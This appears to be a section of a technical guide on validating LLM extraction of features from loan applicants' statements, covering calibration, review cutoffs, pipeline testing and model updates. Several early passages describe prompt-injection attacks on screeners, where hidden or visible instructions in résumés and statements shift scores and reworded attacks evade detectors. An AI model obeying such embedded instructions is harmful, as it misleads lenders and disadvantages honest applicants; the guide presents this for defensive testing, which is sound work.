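**Human review.** Reviewers should see a random sample of high-scoring cases as well as cases near the cutoff, with the page image next to the extracted text. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cutoff, but in their experiment DeepSeek-V3.2 moved some weaker candidates almost to the top, where a reviewer who only looked near the cutoff would miss them.

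The model's explanation may help a reviewer find successful attacks. In all 93 cases where manipulation reversed a decision in Roy and colleagues' study, the stated justification had a new problem, such as marking a requirement as met when the résumé did not support it. Such problems appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. A model can hardly give a sound reason for a decision that the evidence contradicts, so checking each stated fact against the visible page should catch many embedded instructions, though a false claim in the visible text would pass.

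### Test the defences together

The lender should run a paired test on the complete system. Security staff add instructions and false claims, some visible and some hidden, to copies of real statements, then compare the labels with those for the originals. As in the stance test, they should also run the originals twice.

The test should count changed decisions as well as changed labels. Barach counts an attack as successful only if the screener obeys it, the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the candidate moves into the top category. This is more useful than counting how many attacks a filter detects, because an undetected attack that changes nothing does no harm. The extractor reports the claims in a document, so a visible false claim should change the label. The lender therefore has to test whether its later checks catch the claim.

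The test also needs wording that the filters' builders have not seen. When Barach reworded the instructions, the detector's success rate fell from 100% to 89%. All four attacks it missed were visible. Barach argues that attackers therefore face a dilemma, because a human reader would notice text that evades the detector. But this helps only if someone reads the document, which often doesn't happen in an automated pipeline.

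### Innocent formatting and false accusations

Hidden text does not prove that an applicant cheated, because the applicant may have used a template without knowing what it contained. Detection methods also make mistakes. The false alarms from Zhang and colleagues' visual rules included decorative text, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. The page comparison sometimes reported visible text as missing.

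At the rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, the visual rules would flag about 128 of 10,000 applicants, and about 18 of those flags would be wrong. If the wrongly flagged applicants were rejected automatically, they would be punished for their formatting and might never learn why.

Published precision figures can make the risk of wrongly flagging honest people look smaller than it is. The guard model in the grading experiment had a precision of 99.6% on one kind of attack, but about half of the answers in that test contained an attack. The figures imply that it flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If only 100 of 10,000 applicants tried such an attack, it would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 37 honest people, so its precision would be about 72%. Barach's detector had no false alarms, but it was tested on only 32 clean documents, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high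 as about 9%.

False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Barach notes that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to an applicant. Zhang and colleagues found higher flag rates for applicants in Asia and Europe than in North America (1.29%, 1.23% and 1.01% in the newer dataset). They did not report precision by region, so false alarms could explain some of the difference. A lender should compare the false alarm rate between groups, just as it compares the extractor's sensitivity.

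The lender can avoid most accusations by removing hidden text from every file and processing only the visible page. Hidden text then doesn't affect the application, whether the applicant added it deliberately or it came from an odd template. If the lender also wants to investigate deliberate deception, a person should look at the flagged excerpt on the page, and the applicant should have a chance to explain it or send a clean copy before the flag affects any decision.

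## Calibrate confidence and decide what to automate

The lender has reason to send a file to a person if it contains hidden text, the statement is ambiguous or the applicant is near the cutoff. But staff can't read 10,000 statements closely, so the lender needs to know which of the extractor's labels are most likely to be wrong. A *confidence score* is a number from 0 to 1 that should equal the chance that a label is right. If the scores are accurate, software can act on the high-scoring labels while people read the statements with lower-scoring labels.

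### Where a confidence score comes from

The lender can ask the model for a number along with the label, such as "stable, 85%". This works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The number describes the chosen label, so "not stable, 85%" means a 15% probability that the income is stable. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) recommends always making this conversion before using the number as a probability.

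Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and software can read the probability of the token that gives the answer. Including other tokens can make the score less reliable. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), the average probability over the answer alone had an AUC of 0.80 for separating correct answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.64 for the average over the model's whole output, including the formatting.

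Many suppliers do not reveal token probabilities, and these probabilities can mislead when a model reasons before it answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose, but most answers still had a probability near 1. The reasoning had already determined the answer, so the final token only copied it, and the token's probability did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. Training on labelled answers without reasoning gave much better calibration but about 3 points lower accuracy.

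The lender can also run the extractor several times and use the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence, which its repeatability test already provides. Agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the grades, but the models were right only 69% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and model size.

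A second model can check the first model's work. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) send the document and the extracted values to a checking model five times in parallel. Some of the prompts cover the whole output and others cover each field. Models often make the same mistakes, so the checking model may repeat the first model's.

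Finally, the lender can train a small classifier to predict which of the extractor's labels are wrong, using the sample of statements its underwriters have labelled. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) did this for values extracted from invoices. GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once by looking for each field and once by listing the values that stood out on the page. The classifier combined 40 signals, including whether the two readings agreed and how legible the text was. Its AUC was 0.928, compared with 0.692 for the model's stated confidence, 0.705 for token probabilities and 0.744 for agreement across five runs. The test set had only 267 fields, and Kumar works for Perfios, a software company, so the exact figures need confirmation.

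The firms that Goh and Mueller surveyed did not want to train error detectors, which need labelled data and must be retrained whenever the language model changes. A lender that has followed the earlier steps already has the labels, but it would still have to retrain the detector.

### Measure calibration and resolution

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. The lender sorts its labelled statements into bins by confidence score and calculates

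ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If every case in a bin has the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- *Reliability* is the average of (confidence − accuracy)² over the bins, weighted by their size. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better.
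- *Resolution* is the weighted average of (accuracy in the bin − overall accuracy)², and higher is better.
- *Uncertainty* is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which no confidence score can change.

Suppose the lender's extractor gets 860 of 1,000 labels right. One confidence score is 0.86 for every label. Another is 0.85 for 800 labels, of which 760 (95%) are right, and 0.60 for the other 200, of which 100 (50%) are right.

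| | Constant score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.010 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.032 |
| Uncertainty | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.098 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but the lender can't use it to choose which statements to read. The two-level score is miscalibrated, but it identifies 200 statements that contain 100 of the 140 errors.

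### When low calibration error is misleading

Alves and Vermeersch found this problem in real scores. They had a small language model answer 10,705 questions and compared several ways of scoring each answer. The model got 81% of the questions right. One scoring method was a trained "head", a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that takes as input the model's internal state after the last token of the answer. Others were classifiers that use only the text of the question and answer, so they also work for closed models.

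| Source of the score | ECE | Resolution | AUC | Answers automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| Same model asked to judge the answer | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Trained head | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

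The two prompted scores had the lowest calibration error in the table because they clustered near the model's overall accuracy, much like the constant score above. The model's own statements took only 8 distinct values across all 10,705 answers, and its judgments took 13, so almost no cutoff could select a highly accurate group. The trained head had one of the higher calibration errors but separated right from wrong answers far better. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it left for human reviewers were wrong.

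The experiment used one model with 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones a lender would probably use, and a larger model might judge its own answers better. About 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer appears in a supplied passage, so the task is more like extracting a start date than making a broad judgment. On six other question-answering datasets, the head could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a cutoff chosen afterwards to suit those datasets. No other score could automate more than 0.4%. The head also needs access to the model's internal state, which suppliers of closed models do not provide.

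Larger models produce coarse scores too. Sun and colleagues tested 25 combinations of nine models and three yes-or-no benchmarks. The models' stated confidence allowed a median of only six cutoffs, and a median of 58% of cases shared the most common value. An operator who wanted to automate the most confident 70% of cases might find no cutoff that selects that share. Asking for three decimal places did not help, and it made the ranking of cases worse in all six combinations where this was tested.

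Combining the answers to ten narrower questions raised the median number of cutoffs to 228, but it cost ten times as much and improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Sun and colleagues conclude that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well, but their measure also rewards correct labels, so an accurate model can score well on it even if its confidence hardly varies.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that stated confidence was the best calibrated of three scores when seven models graded students' answers. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement across five runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. But among the larger models, token probabilities separated right grades from wrong ones slightly better on two of the three datasets. 86% of stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, so a cutoff of 0.8 would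 have accepted most grades. With an error limit of 5%, even the best results allowed only about 11% to 20% of the grades to be automated.

### Recalibrate on labelled documents

Miscalibration is much easier to fix than poor resolution. The lender takes labelled statements that it has not used to build the extractor or the score, and learns what each score means in practice. For the two-level score, 0.85 becomes 0.95 and 0.60 becomes 0.50. For a continuous score, Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

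logit(corrected score) = *a* × logit(original score) + *b*

In Alves and Vermeersch's study, Platt scaling reduced the trained head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Platt scaling keeps cases in the same order, so it cannot help a score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. After rescaling, the head had a Brier score of 0.09, while the model's own statements of confidence stayed at 0.15.

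The lender has to test the correction on statements that it did not use for fitting. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, show why with Laya, a model that assigns a probability to each option in a list. They sorted 1,065 questions into four groups by type and number of options, and measured the average ECE across the groups. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, reduced this average to zero on the data used for fitting but only to 0.108 on other data.

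They avoided wasting labels by cross-fitting, which means fitting the correction on four-fifths of the data, applying it to the remaining fifth and rotating until every case has been corrected. Temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction, did about equally well on both kinds of data and worked with ten labelled questions per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80. These numbers are only a rough guide, because language models wrote and labelled all the questions. Checking calibration takes more labels than fitting the correction. In a group of 25 questions, even a perfectly calibrated score could have shown an ECE of about 0.20 by chance.

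### Check calibration by group

A low overall ECE can also hide groups with opposite errors. Before any correction, Laya had an ECE of 0.073 over all questions but an average of 0.143 across the four groups. Its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with more than ten options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall ECE. A single correction for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite changes. Correcting each group separately lowered the average across groups to 0.073.

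The lender might see the same problem with scanned letters and typed forms. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, every label has a score of 0.90, and the extractor is right on 95% of typed forms and 85% of scans. The score is perfectly calibrated overall, yet the error rate is three times as high on scans as on typed forms. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. No adjustment to the score can separate the wrong answers from the correct ones, because they all have the same score. The system needs other information, such as whether the answer involves a unit of time.

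The lender should also compare calibration between men and women and between other protected groups. If calibration differs, the lender should look for a cause in the documents, such as scan quality, as it would for unequal error rates, and recalibrate on that cause instead of on sex or race.

### Use the probability in the decision

The software can use a calibrated probability directly in the risk estimate. In the sycophancy example, a 0.70 probability of stable income gave a default risk of 9.5%, so the lender refused the loan. If the software had first rounded 0.70 to "stable", the fixed rule would have assigned a risk of 5% and the lender would have approved it.

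Rounding therefore approves everyone with a probability between 0.50 and 0.733, whom the lender would refuse if it used the weighted risk. Among 1,000 applicants with a probability of 0.60, about 600 have stable incomes and 400 do not. The lender should expect 600 × 5% + 400 × 20% = 110 defaults, but rounding predicts only 1,000 × 5% = 50. With weighting, the lender predicts the total correctly but refuses all 1,000 applicants, including the 600 with stable incomes. These are good cases to send to a person, who could use payslips to tell the two groups apart.

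Weighting works only if the probability is calibrated. If the extractor outputs 0.70 when the true probability is 0.85, the true risk is 7.25% and the lender refuses someone it should approve. The calculation also assumes that the default rates of 5% and 20% hold at every level of confidence, which is false if people about to default write more convincingly than others. A downstream model trained on past probabilities and repayments can adjust for both problems, but the lender has to retrain it whenever a new extractor changes the scores.

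*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tests whether keeping the probabilities improves a later regression. Three models gave each news sentence, online comment and protest report a probability for every category. Wang and Li ran each regression twice, once with the probabilities and once with hard labels (only the most probable category).

Without human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate coefficients than hard labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-32B on news sentences, their average error was clearly higher, at 16.8 percentage points compared with 12.3 for hard labels. When Wang and Li corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels, the probabilities did better in all nine combinations. They reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% in a form of prediction-powered inference, and by 0.6% to 4.1% in design-based supervised learning. With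 small samples, using probabilities in design-based supervised learning reduced the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy by about 6% to 12% on two of the datasets, and by less on the third.

These regressions used the label as the outcome rather than as a feature, and their purpose was to estimate coefficients, not to make decisions about individuals, so the results don't show that probabilities improve loan decisions. They do suggest that the lender should store the probabilities, because it can round them later, and check them against human labels before relying on them.

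### Decide when to pay for a review

Suppose a wrong reading costs 50 and a review costs 5, in any currency. If the chance of error is *e*, acting on the label without review has an expected cost of 50*e*. A review costs 5 whatever the label, assuming that the reviewer corrects any error. Automation is cheaper when

50*e* < 5, or *e* < 0.10

The lender should therefore automate a label only if its chance of error is below 10%, which means a calibrated confidence above 0.90. In general, the limit on the chance of error is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For the 1,000 statements above, the rule gives these results.

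| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 0 | 140 | 7,000 |
| Follow the constant score (0.86) | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Follow the two-level score before recalibration (0.85 and 0.60) | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Follow the two-level score after recalibration (0.95 and 0.50) | 200 | 40 | 3,000 |

Saving money here requires a confidence score with both resolution and calibration. The constant score is the same for every label, so it can't be used to identify the safe ones, and the original two-level score is too low for its best labels.

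The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If wrongly marking an income as stable costs 100 and wrongly marking one as unstable costs 50, the error limits are 5% for "stable" labels and 10% for "not stable" ones. The cost of a wrongful refusal should include the harm to the applicant as well as the lender's lost profit. The lender can also skip the review if the applicant's other features would lead to the same decision with either label, because an error would then do little harm.

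Better-calibrated scores do not always lead to better decisions. Dey and colleagues applied the same rule to answers to maths problems, counting a review as a tenth as bad as an error. Adjusting one model's scores to new problems lowered its highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. The cutoff was 0.90, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73.0% to zero. The lender should check how many cases have scores very close to its cutoff.

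It should also choose the cutoff by calculating the total cost on labelled files, not only by reading the score as a probability. In another comparison by Dey and colleagues, cutoffs fitted to the original scores had lower average costs in 23 of 24 settings than cutoffs fitted to the recalibrated scores.

Khan and Misri found that using a separate cutoff for each group could automate almost as many questions as recalibrating the scores. With a target error of 10%, a single cutoff automated only 6.9% of questions using Laya's original scores and 46.3% using the recalibrated scores. Separate cutoffs on the original scores automated 45.4%. But none of the three methods reliably kept errors below 10% on questions not used to choose the cutoffs.

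### What a conformal guarantee covers

A cutoff that just meets the target on a labelled sample will often miss it on new documents. Conformal methods add a margin to account for this. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes a version for language-model outputs.

1. The lender sets a maximum error rate α for automated labels and a maximum chance δ that the procedure will fail to keep errors below it.
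2. It starts with a high cutoff and measures the error rate among the *n* labelled cases above it.
3. It adds a margin of √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n*).
4. If the total is no more than α, it lowers the cutoff and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and uses the last cutoff that passed.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. The two-level score puts 800 labelled statements in its upper level, with an error rate of 5%. Adding the margin of 4.3 points gives 9.3%, which is below α, so the cutoff passes. Including the other 200 statements raises the error rate to 14%, so the lower cutoff fails. If the lender had labelled only 200 statements, with 160 in the upper level, the margin would be 9.7 points and the lender couldn't automate any decisions. At a 5% error rate, it needs about 600 labelled statements above the cutoff. Kotte also tests formulas that give smaller margins, so a cutoff can pass with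 fewer labelled statements.

No method can avoid a certain amount of review. If the extractor is wrong on a share μ of all cases, the best possible score would send only wrong labels to people. After reviewing a share *q*, the error rate among the rest would be (μ − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*). For this to be no more than α, the lender must review at least

*q* = (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

With 14% errors and a 5% target, at least 0.09 ÷ 0.95 = 9.5% of statements must be sent for review. With the two-level score, the share is 20%, because half of the labels in its lower level are right.

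The guarantee covers the average over all automated labels, not any one applicant or any group that the lender has not tested separately. It assumes that the underwriters' labels are correct and that the labelled and future statements are independent draws from the same population. The second assumption would fail in a recession or if the lender began advertising to a new kind of customer. Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such cases, the error rate of the automated outputs also exceeded the target. Adjusting the cutoff after each observed result did not reduce that number at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested.

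Even without such a shift, the most successful of Kotte's three methods could certify a cutoff in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, for targets of 20% or less. This was mainly because the models made too many errors. A lender that extracts simple facts will probably do better, but it should compare its overall error rate with the target before it invests in the method.

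### Combine confidence across several features

A loan file usually contains several extracted features, and the lender may want one confidence score for the whole file. Multiplying the individual scores gives the chance that all the features are right only if their errors are independent. If three features each have a confidence of 0.95, the product is 0.857, but the true chance is 0.95 if the errors always occur together and 0.85 if they never do. For ten such features, the product is 0.60, and the true chance could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

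Errors in the same file often occur together. Kumar concludes that unreadable text or a confusing layout in the document causes many extraction errors. A classifier that used only signals from the text-recognition software predicted errors about as well as one that used only the language model's token probabilities (AUCs of 0.896 and 0.880).

When errors occur together, the product understates the chance that the whole file is right, and the lender pays for unnecessary reviews. Assuming independence is more dangerous when the lender relies on several features that agree, because one mistake can make all of them wrong, as it could with the three favourable answers about income stability.

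Goh and Mueller combine the field scores with a harmonic mean, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1 ÷ score. For fields with scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98, the ordinary mean is 0.54 and the harmonic mean is 0.10, so one low score is enough to move the file toward the front of the review queue. The harmonic mean is useful for ordering files, but it is not a probability. Three fields at 0.95 have a harmonic mean of 0.95, the same as one field alone.

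To turn the combined score into a probability, the lender can have underwriters check every feature in a sample of complete files, then recalibrate the score against the share of files with no errors. A better method is to run the downstream model on both the extracted and the corrected features, and calibrate the score against how often the two decisions agree. A file with a slightly wrong start date then counts as a success if the error doesn't change the decision, and reviewers can concentrate on files where an error would change it.

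## Test the whole pipeline before release and after every change

Testing the extractor alone is not enough, because whether an extraction error changes a decision depends on how the rest of the pipeline uses the feature. The pipeline can fail even when the extractor works well. For example, the code that reads the extractor's answers might turn an empty reply into "not stable", or the applicant's bank records might already contain everything the feature adds. Some extraction errors also leave the decision unchanged. If the extractor reads a start date in March 2022 as June 2022, the 12-month rule still gives "stable".

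In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (2026), Schipper, Belgers and colleagues measured both the labels and the final predictions. They trained a model to predict appendicitis from vital signs and 16 signs and symptoms, using 268 emergency reports that researchers had labelled by hand. They tested it on 68 other patients, with the signs and symptoms labelled by a small language model or by a physician.

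| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | AUC of the appendicitis model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, short prompt | 91.0% | 0.871 |
| Qwen2.5, detailed prompt | 92.9% | 0.911 |
| Physician A | 96.1% | 0.917 |
| Physician B | 95.1% | 0.924 |

The detailed prompt improved label accuracy by 1.9 points and the AUC by 0.040. Using Physician B's labels improved accuracy by another 2.2 points, but the AUC by only 0.013. Chance could explain much of this pattern. With 68 patients, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.08 for an AUC near 0.9, far wider than the margins of 0.02 or less in the paper.

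The lender should run four tests before release, starting with whether the feature is useful at all.

### Compare the pipeline with and without the feature

The lender trains the downstream model twice on one period's applications, once with the extracted feature and once without it, then compares the two models on applications from a later period. Randomly splitting a single period's applications is a weaker test because both halves come from the same economy and the same mix of applicants. The comparison should count approvals and defaults at the real cutoff, since AUC can improve without changing any decisions.

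*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports this kind of comparison for share trading. A language model read each day's news and company filings and scored every share on features such as sentiment and how much the reports conflicted. A trading program trained on data from 2023 and 2024 used these scores alongside prices. The table gives the program's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

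| Inputs | First half of 2025 (tariff shock) | Second half of 2025 (calmer) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Prices and language-model features | −0.41 | 1.00 |

Yang has only weak evidence for concluding that features can be predictive and still add noise to decisions after an economic shock. The abstract says the features predicted returns on held-out data, but the supporting figures come from the 2023–2024 training period. Even then, the average correlation with later returns was at most 0.04. In a check on February 2025, the chosen prompt's predictions had a slightly negative correlation with returns. The features may therefore have had little predictive value even before the shock. Results also varied so much between five training runs that neither difference in the table is statistically significant.

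Yang's advice to test on a period of stress as well as a calm one is still sound. The lender could use applications from the last recession. If it has none, it can reweight recent applications so that those from people with stable incomes count less, though this will not reproduce every effect of a recession.

### Add errors and count changed decisions

The next test measures how much damage the extractor's known errors do.

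1. The lender runs the downstream model on files with reference labels and records each decision.
2. It changes labels at random at the measured error rates, which are 10% for stable incomes and 20% for the rest.
3. It runs the downstream model again and counts the decisions that change in each direction.
4. It repeats the last two steps a few hundred times to see how much the counts vary.

In 1,000 files, 600 of them from people with stable incomes, this changes about 140 labels, 60 in the stable-income files and 80 in the others. Suppose that other features, such as missed payments, put 30% of applicants so far from the cutoff that the label makes no difference. The other 70% of the changed labels then change about 98 decisions, causing 42 wrongful refusals and 56 wrongful approvals.

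If the error rates differ between groups, or between people who repay and people who default, the simulation should use the separate rates. If real errors tend to occur together in the same file, the simulated errors should too. The lender can then raise the simulated error rates to find out how much worse the extractor could get before the pipeline's results become unacceptable.

*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) describes a similar procedure for medical models. In its example, a diabetes model was tested with measured height and weight, but a clinic plans to use it with self-reported figures. The analyst writes a formula for the difference between the two measurements, takes plausible values for it from published studies, and simulates the effect on predictions. In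 the paper's general simulations, changes in measurement lowered the AUC from 0.74 to as low as 0.58. In the worst case, the predictions were less accurate than giving everyone the average risk. A lender could run the same analysis before accepting phone photographs instead of typed statements.

Published results on noise can mislead readers who don't check where the noise was added. *Dementia-R1* describes a model that forecasts dementia from clinic notes. Its audit of 600 notes found 11 extraction errors, a rate of 1.8%. In a separate experiment, the researchers corrupted 70% of the extracted test scores that the model practised predicting early in training, and the AUC fell only from 0.795 to 0.790. The model did not use those scores to make its forecasts, so the result does not show that the forecasts would tolerate errors in the scores they rely on.

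Much of the tolerance comes from the training method. The model made eight attempts at each score and learned only from differences in how well they did. If all eight missed a corrupted score, the model learned nothing from it, so the false value did little harm. The early stage may also have added little in this test, which used only 1,000 samples. In the main experiment, a version trained without that stage had an AUC of 0.799.

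Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the lender's situation. When the researchers hid the results of one memory and reasoning test at the time of the forecast, the AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.794. This shows that the forecast depends on the information the model receives, although hiding a score is not the same as giving the model a wrong one.

The downstream model also affects how much noise a pipeline can tolerate. *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* added errors to the text of hospital records, then used them to predict deaths. A logistic regression on word frequencies performed well at error rates below 10% and got worse above that. Models that used embeddings began to get worse at lower error rates.

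### Count decisions in the paired tests

The lender has already run paired tests for opinions, names, dialects and manipulative text. It should now send both versions of each document through the whole pipeline and count how many decisions differ, because the same change in a score can get one applicant a loan and make no difference to another.

If the test set includes extra applicants near the cutoff, as advised earlier, the lender must reweight the results to estimate the effect on all applicants. Suppose half of 200 test pairs are near the cutoff, but only 10% of real applicants are. If 12 of the 100 pairs near the cutoff get different decisions and none of the others do, the raw rate is 6%. The estimate for all applicants is 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 0% = 1.2%. The 12% also matters because it is the risk of a different decision for an applicant near the cutoff.

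### Run the pipeline unseen

In the last test, the pipeline processes live applications while staff decide as usual, without seeing its output. The San Diego sepsis system ran this way. Running on live files reveals problems that a prepared sample can miss, such as sideways scans, letters in other languages, or a supplier's service that slows down on Monday mornings.

Suppose the pipeline and the underwriters disagree on 120 of 1,000 applications. Senior staff should read those 120 files without knowing which decision came from the pipeline. They should also read a random sample of the other 880, since the pipeline and the underwriters can make the same mistake.

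The lender should keep the records of people whom the underwriters approved but the pipeline would have refused. These people receive loans, so the lender will learn whether they repay. It could not learn this after release, because the pipeline would refuse them.

A trial run hidden from applicants and staff cannot show how they will react to the system. Applicants have no reason yet to tailor their writing to it, and staff have had no chance to start relying on its labels.

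### What a new model version can do

Suppose the pipeline passes all four tests and goes live. Some months later, the supplier updates the language model, and the extractor's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while its sensitivity stays at 0.90.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants labelled "stable" and approved | 6,200 | 7,000 |
| Their predicted default rate | 6.9% | 6.9% |
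| Their actual default rate | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Defaults among them | 430 | 590 |

No individual approval looks wrong, because every approved applicant has a "stable" label and an estimated risk of 6.9%, which is below the 9% cutoff. Their actual default rate of 8.4% is also below the cutoff. But the lender has approved 800 more people who each have a 20% risk of default, and it will see about 590 defaults instead of the roughly 485 it expects.

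Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give the theory behind this. Miscalibration comes from a change in measurement between development and use, not from measurement error itself, which a trained model already allows for. One way to detect it is to fit the equation

logit(actual risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

where *b* is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread correctly. Below 1 they are too extreme, and above 1 they are too close to the average. After the update, the lender's "not stable" group defaults at 17.0%, compared with a prediction of 17.6%, so the slope is

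*b* = [logit(17.0%) − logit(8.4%)] ÷ [logit(17.6%) − logit(6.9%)] = 0.76

A more accurate extractor also disturbs the calibration. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, switching to a more precise measurement after the model was developed raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.745, but the typical calibration slope was 3.1. If the lender's new version made no mistakes, people labelled "stable" would default at 5%, but the downstream model would still predict 6.9%, so the lender would overcharge its safest borrowers. After any substantial change, the lender should therefore run the new version on past borrowers' statements and refit the downstream model. It can do this only if it has kept the original text.

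### Improvements that create new errors

An update can raise overall accuracy and still misread people whom the old version read correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these cases, known as negative flips. The negative flip rate is

share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong

Suppose the old extractor labels 860 of 1,000 statements correctly. The new one corrects 70 of the 140 errors but makes 50 new ones, so accuracy rises from 86% to 88%. The negative flip rate, the share of previously correct labels that are now wrong, is 50 ÷ 860 = 5.8%. If most of those 50 new errors affect seasonal workers, the update has made the system worse for them.

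Sheng and Lu tested updates to small open models. On a set of programming problems, each update broke between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 answers the older version had got right. These were not simply the problems that were hardest for the old model. The new model's confidence was a useful warning sign on multiple-choice questions, but no single sign worked best for every task and update. The lender should therefore run both versions on the same documents and read every case where they differ, rather than check only low-confidence statements.

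A newer release is not necessarily better for a given task. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later releases scored higher on average, but scores varied widely among models released in the same period. It recommends freezing the model version and evaluating again before upgrading.

### The release test

Medical laboratories check their instruments with control materials, and *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* applies the same idea to language models that suppliers may change without notice. The lender can do this with a fixed set of documents, perhaps 1,000 statements with reference labels, plus the altered copies from its paired tests. Nobody should use these documents to improve the prompt.

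The lender runs the set whenever it changes any part of the pipeline. As *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out, a new model version, an edited prompt or a different document collection can alter results without any visible change in the main application's code. New scanning software can too. For each run, the lender should record:

- sensitivity and specificity, overall and for each group
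- labels and decisions that were right before and are now wrong
- the share of answers that are "cannot tell" or have an invalid format
- predicted risks, compared with known repayments where the set includes past borrowers

The format check catches failures unrelated to the model's reading ability. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions returned empty JSON and one wrapped its answers in extra layers of data. Code written for the old format could then lose a correct label.

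Camuffo and colleagues suggest pausing if kappa on the fixed set changes by more than 0.05. The lender's update would trigger this rule, because kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.52. The lender should also set separate limits for sensitivity and specificity, because kappa can stay almost the same when the type of error changes. The strict and lenient extractors described earlier had almost equal kappas, so a switch from one to the other would not trigger a pause, even though it would replace wrongful refusals with wrongful approvals.

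It should also run the set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, even when nothing seems to have changed, because a pinned model version may not always behave the same way. In *Test Before You Deploy*, code from one model passed every test and then failed one the next day. The paper suggests a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure as the likely cause, though ordinary random variation could also explain a single failure.

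If a new version fails, the lender keeps the old one and looks for the cause. Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so the lender should start testing replacements well before that happens.

### Watch for drift

Between releases, the documents themselves can change. The lender should compare the distribution of each feature with its distribution at release. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring software commonly uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous values and the population stability index (PSI) for categories. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The PSI is

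PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

After the lender's update, the share of applicants labelled "stable" rises from 62% to 70%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.08 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.62) − 0.08 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.38) = 0.029. A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1, so a lender following it would miss a change that adds 160 defaults. An ordinary test of the two percentages is more sensitive. With 500 new applications, the 8-point rise is more than three times the standard error.

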